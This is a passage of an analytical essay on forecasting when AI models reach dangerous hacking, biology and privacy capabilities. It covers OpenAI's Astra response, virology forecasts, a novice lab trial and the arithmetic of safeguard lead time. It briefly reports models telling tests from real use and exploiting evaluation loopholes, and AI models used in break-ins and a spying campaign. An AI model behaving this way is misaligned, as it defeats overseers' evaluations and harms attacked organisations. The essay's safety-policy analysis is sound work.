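OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra workloads were still paused while engineers moved them to safer systems. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still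 on hold. OpenAI was also responding to a recent break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company, by OpenAI models other than Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports the final rating.

The framework made OpenAI act before it was certain and before it released the model. But the safeguards were supposed to be in place during development, and OpenAI was still building them after Astra might have needed them. The company knew far more about Astra than any outside forecaster could, and it had published its first framework more than two and a half years earlier, but defining a dangerous capability doesn't predict when a model will reach it.

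People can also disagree about whether Astra crossed the threshold. InfoQ reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in an operating system's kernel and wrote working exploits, but experts led that testing, so it is unclear how much they helped. Irregular found that the model solved none of its "Elite" challenges. OpenAI may well have had other evidence, but words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for disagreement about whether a threshold has been crossed, just as "near term" does about whether a forecast was right.

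### A virology test and a laboratory

Biology is a useful comparison because forecasters there gave dates. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about solving practical laboratory problems, and 57 virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

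The median respondent expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared OpenAI's o3 with the virologists. They found that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

This error affected the experts' risk estimates. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Taken literally, the experts' estimate should have risen fivefold once they saw o3's result. They also thought safeguards could prevent most of such an increase. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if developers also stopped people from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers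 to screen customers and orders.

An experiment then surprised forecasters in the opposite direction. In summer 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks related to making a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the results for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%. Superforecasters expected 16% and virologists 40%.

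By then o3 had already matched the top team of virologists, yet the median respondent in this second survey put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. The second survey's respondents answered a slightly different question from the first panel, but the fivefold increase may have been a poor guide to what experts would believe once AI had passed the test.

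The trial is weak evidence that AI was useless. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. It is also unclear how much of the difficulty was physical. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one task. They found that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, whereas the original analysis had suggested that 56 got through the planning stage, which needed only a computer. Twelve people then succeeded in the laboratory, so the success rate at the physical stage may have been as high as 41%, not 21%, although the 29 were perhaps more capable than the rest. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

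The lesson from hacking applies only partly to biology. In both fields, people underestimated how soon general models would do well on difficult tests. But a hacking agent works entirely in software, where it can check an exploit at once and try again for very little money. Someone in a laboratory needs materials and equipment, may wait days for a result, and may not know why an experiment failed. A forecaster who halved the expected time to every threshold because of what happened in hacking would have been more accurate on the virology test but less accurate on the laboratory trial.

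Physical work may not remain a strong barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers. By contrast, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the research on such dangers as nascent and often speculative. The later test and trial are better evidence about skills, but neither measures how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

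### The arithmetic of lead time

Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert four hours, and its best model can now manage 15 minutes. The time horizon has to grow 16-fold, and

months until the threshold = doubling time × log₂(growth needed).

A sixteenfold increase takes four doublings. That gives the developer 32 months at AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months per doubling, or 18.8 months at its February 2026 estimate of 4.7. If the safeguards take 24 months to build and work starts today, they will be ready 8 months early under the November estimate and about 5 months late under the February one.

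| Doubling time | Months until the threshold | Safeguards that take 24 months | Horizon when work should have started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 32 | 8 months early | 30 minutes |
| 6 months | 24 | Just in time | 15 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 18.8 | 5.2 months late | 7 minutes |
| 4.1 months | 16.4 | 7.6 months late | 4 minutes |

The bottom row uses the fastest rate that AISI got when it left out one model at a time. The last column shows how capable the best model is 24 months before the threshold. At 8 months per doubling, 24 months is three doublings, so the model's horizon is half an hour, an eighth of the four-hour threshold. At 4.7 months, it is about five doublings, so the model can handle only seven-minute tasks and probably doesn't worry anyone.

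The 24 months are an assumption. In a post published by METR (2026), a researcher who co-authored the Active Site trial estimates that recent filters against biological and similar misuse took teams of engineers months to develop. A safeguard that takes six months would be ready in time at any of these rates. But replacing old software in hospitals or passing a law can easily take more than two years, and the people responsible can't speed up when a company announces a new model.

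Misjudging a model's current ability can matter as much as misjudging how fast ability grows. If ability doubles every 4.7 months and a test captures only half of what a model can do, the developer has 4.7 months less than it thinks. Peters's extrapolation to February 2026 was more than three doublings below what Lyptus then measured, or roughly 16 months at that rate, though the two studies used different methods.

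### Which remedy corrects which error

Extrapolating measured trends would have improved the forecast for the Cybench hacking benchmark, as Epoch AI's review of the survey suggests. It might also have helped people like Carlini, who took a model's present weaknesses as permanent. It would not have helped the experts of 2018 or 2020 much, because they had no measured hacking horizons to extrapolate. In mathematics, the earlier scores pointed to slow progress. AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction". A sensible forecast would therefore give a date for each plausible doubling time and be revised when new models deviate from the trend.

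Developers could also define thresholds by cost. Anthropic already does this in its threshold for automated research, which a model can meet by replacing all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold for hacking leaves cost out. One of its two tests also requires that no human intervene, so the Chinese spying campaign of 2025 would not have met it, even though Claude did most of the work. A threshold based on cost could include the remaining human labour in the cost of a break-in.

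This remedy would have been most useful for privacy, where almost nobody tracked the falling cost. Suppose researchers had agreed in 2020 to raise the alarm when software could name pseudonymous users with 90% precision for less than $10 per correct name. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested met that standard in February 2026, at least for Hacker News users who had once linked to their real identities. More importantly, the agreement would have required researchers to keep checking the price until then. The price limit is hard to choose because spies, unlike blackmailers, don't need to make a profit.

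Testing models with strong tools and large budgets would have corrected low estimates of what they could already do. On the benchmark Carlini recalled, changing only the software more than doubled a model's score. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has been that testers should match the effort they expect from real adversaries. The laboratory trial had a related problem, because 40% of participants never showed the AI a picture, which might have helped it see what had gone wrong. Evaluators can run both tests with limited computing, like AISI's, to estimate the rate of progress, and tests with strong tools and large budgets to estimate the current level of capability.

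Even a generous test can miss some of a model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Acting before a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold reduces the harm from a wrong forecast, though it would not have corrected any forecast. Good evidence often comes too late to act on. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. The METR post therefore recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

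In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The laboratory trial suggests that models of that period gave novices less help than most experts feared, so developers may have added these safeguards before they were needed. A year later, OpenAI added safeguards against hacking after they were needed. Acting early in biology probably did much less harm than acting late in hacking.

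How early to start depends on how bad each of those two mistakes is compared with the other. In the lead-time example, suppose doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months are equally likely. Waiting eight months to start avoids eight months of unneeded safeguards in the slow case but adds eight months without protection in the fast case, so it makes sense only if a month of unneeded safeguards is worse than a month without protection. Even if the fast case has only a 10% chance, the developer should start now if a month without protection is more than nine times as bad as a month of unneeded safeguards.

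Publishing dated probabilities would have made forecasts such as "very near-term" less vague, but it would not have made them right. The biologists gave dates and missed by years, though their mistake came to light within months. In another forecast that researchers can check, the people surveyed about the laboratory trial now expect 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks if somebody repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those numbers may prove too low if newer models give better advice.

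Developers could publish similar forecasts about their own thresholds. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to include plans for monitoring future risks, but not the probability that a model will cross a given threshold by a given date. If OpenAI had forecast in January 2026 a 20% chance of a Critical hacking model by the end of the year, the forecast's Brier score would have been a poor 0.64, but hospitals and banks would have had seven months' notice of the possibility. A company may be tempted to publish a reassuring number, so independent forecasters should make their own estimates.

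### Objections

Trends can break in either direction. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat AISI's trend, while Bengio and colleagues think shortages of data or energy could slow progress before 2030. This is a strong reason not to plan around a single date, but a weaker reason not to extrapolate, because someone who ignores the measurements still has to guess, with less to go on. A developer can decide in advance which results would make it change its schedule, so that it doesn't spend months arguing about whether a surprising model was a fluke.

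Ability is also different from harm. AISI says its measurements can't show how well models would do against defended real systems, and phishing reports did not jump when AI learned to write good emails. A developer that predicted disaster from every high score would often be wrong. But records of harm, such as the NCSC's report of the autumn's rise in attacks, arrive too late for a developer to start building a safeguard that takes two years. The METR post separates when to start developing safeguards from when to apply them reliably. Measured ability seems a good enough reason to start the work, and evidence about real attackers can help decide how strict the safeguards should be.

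The company polls of 2017 and 2019 do not seem to have damaged credibility, which critics may cite as a risk of early alarms, but early safeguards do have other drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, and filters against biological misuse sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected.

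Stating a forecast as a probability reduces the damage from a false alarm. If no attack comes, an agency that announced a 20% risk has not been proved wrong, while one that called attacks inevitable loses some trust. Probabilities work better with specialists than with the public, many of whom will take 20% to mean yes or no. They also work only if the agency publishes many forecasts, because a single 20% forecast can hardly ever look wrong.

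The hardest objection to answer is that the record covers only four or five attacks, and those were not independent. General language models drove most of the recent progress on all of them, so a single surprise about these models may account for several of the misses. For the same reason, the mathematics contest and the virology test add less evidence than they seem to.

Such a record can't justify a general correction, such as halving all experts' estimates. Halving them would have moved Aksela and colleagues' roughly correct date for social engineering from December 2024 to December 2023, before anyone had demonstrated fully automated spear phishing by email. The record better supports precautions that a developer can reverse, such as building a filter early and relaxing it if the danger turns out to be further away.
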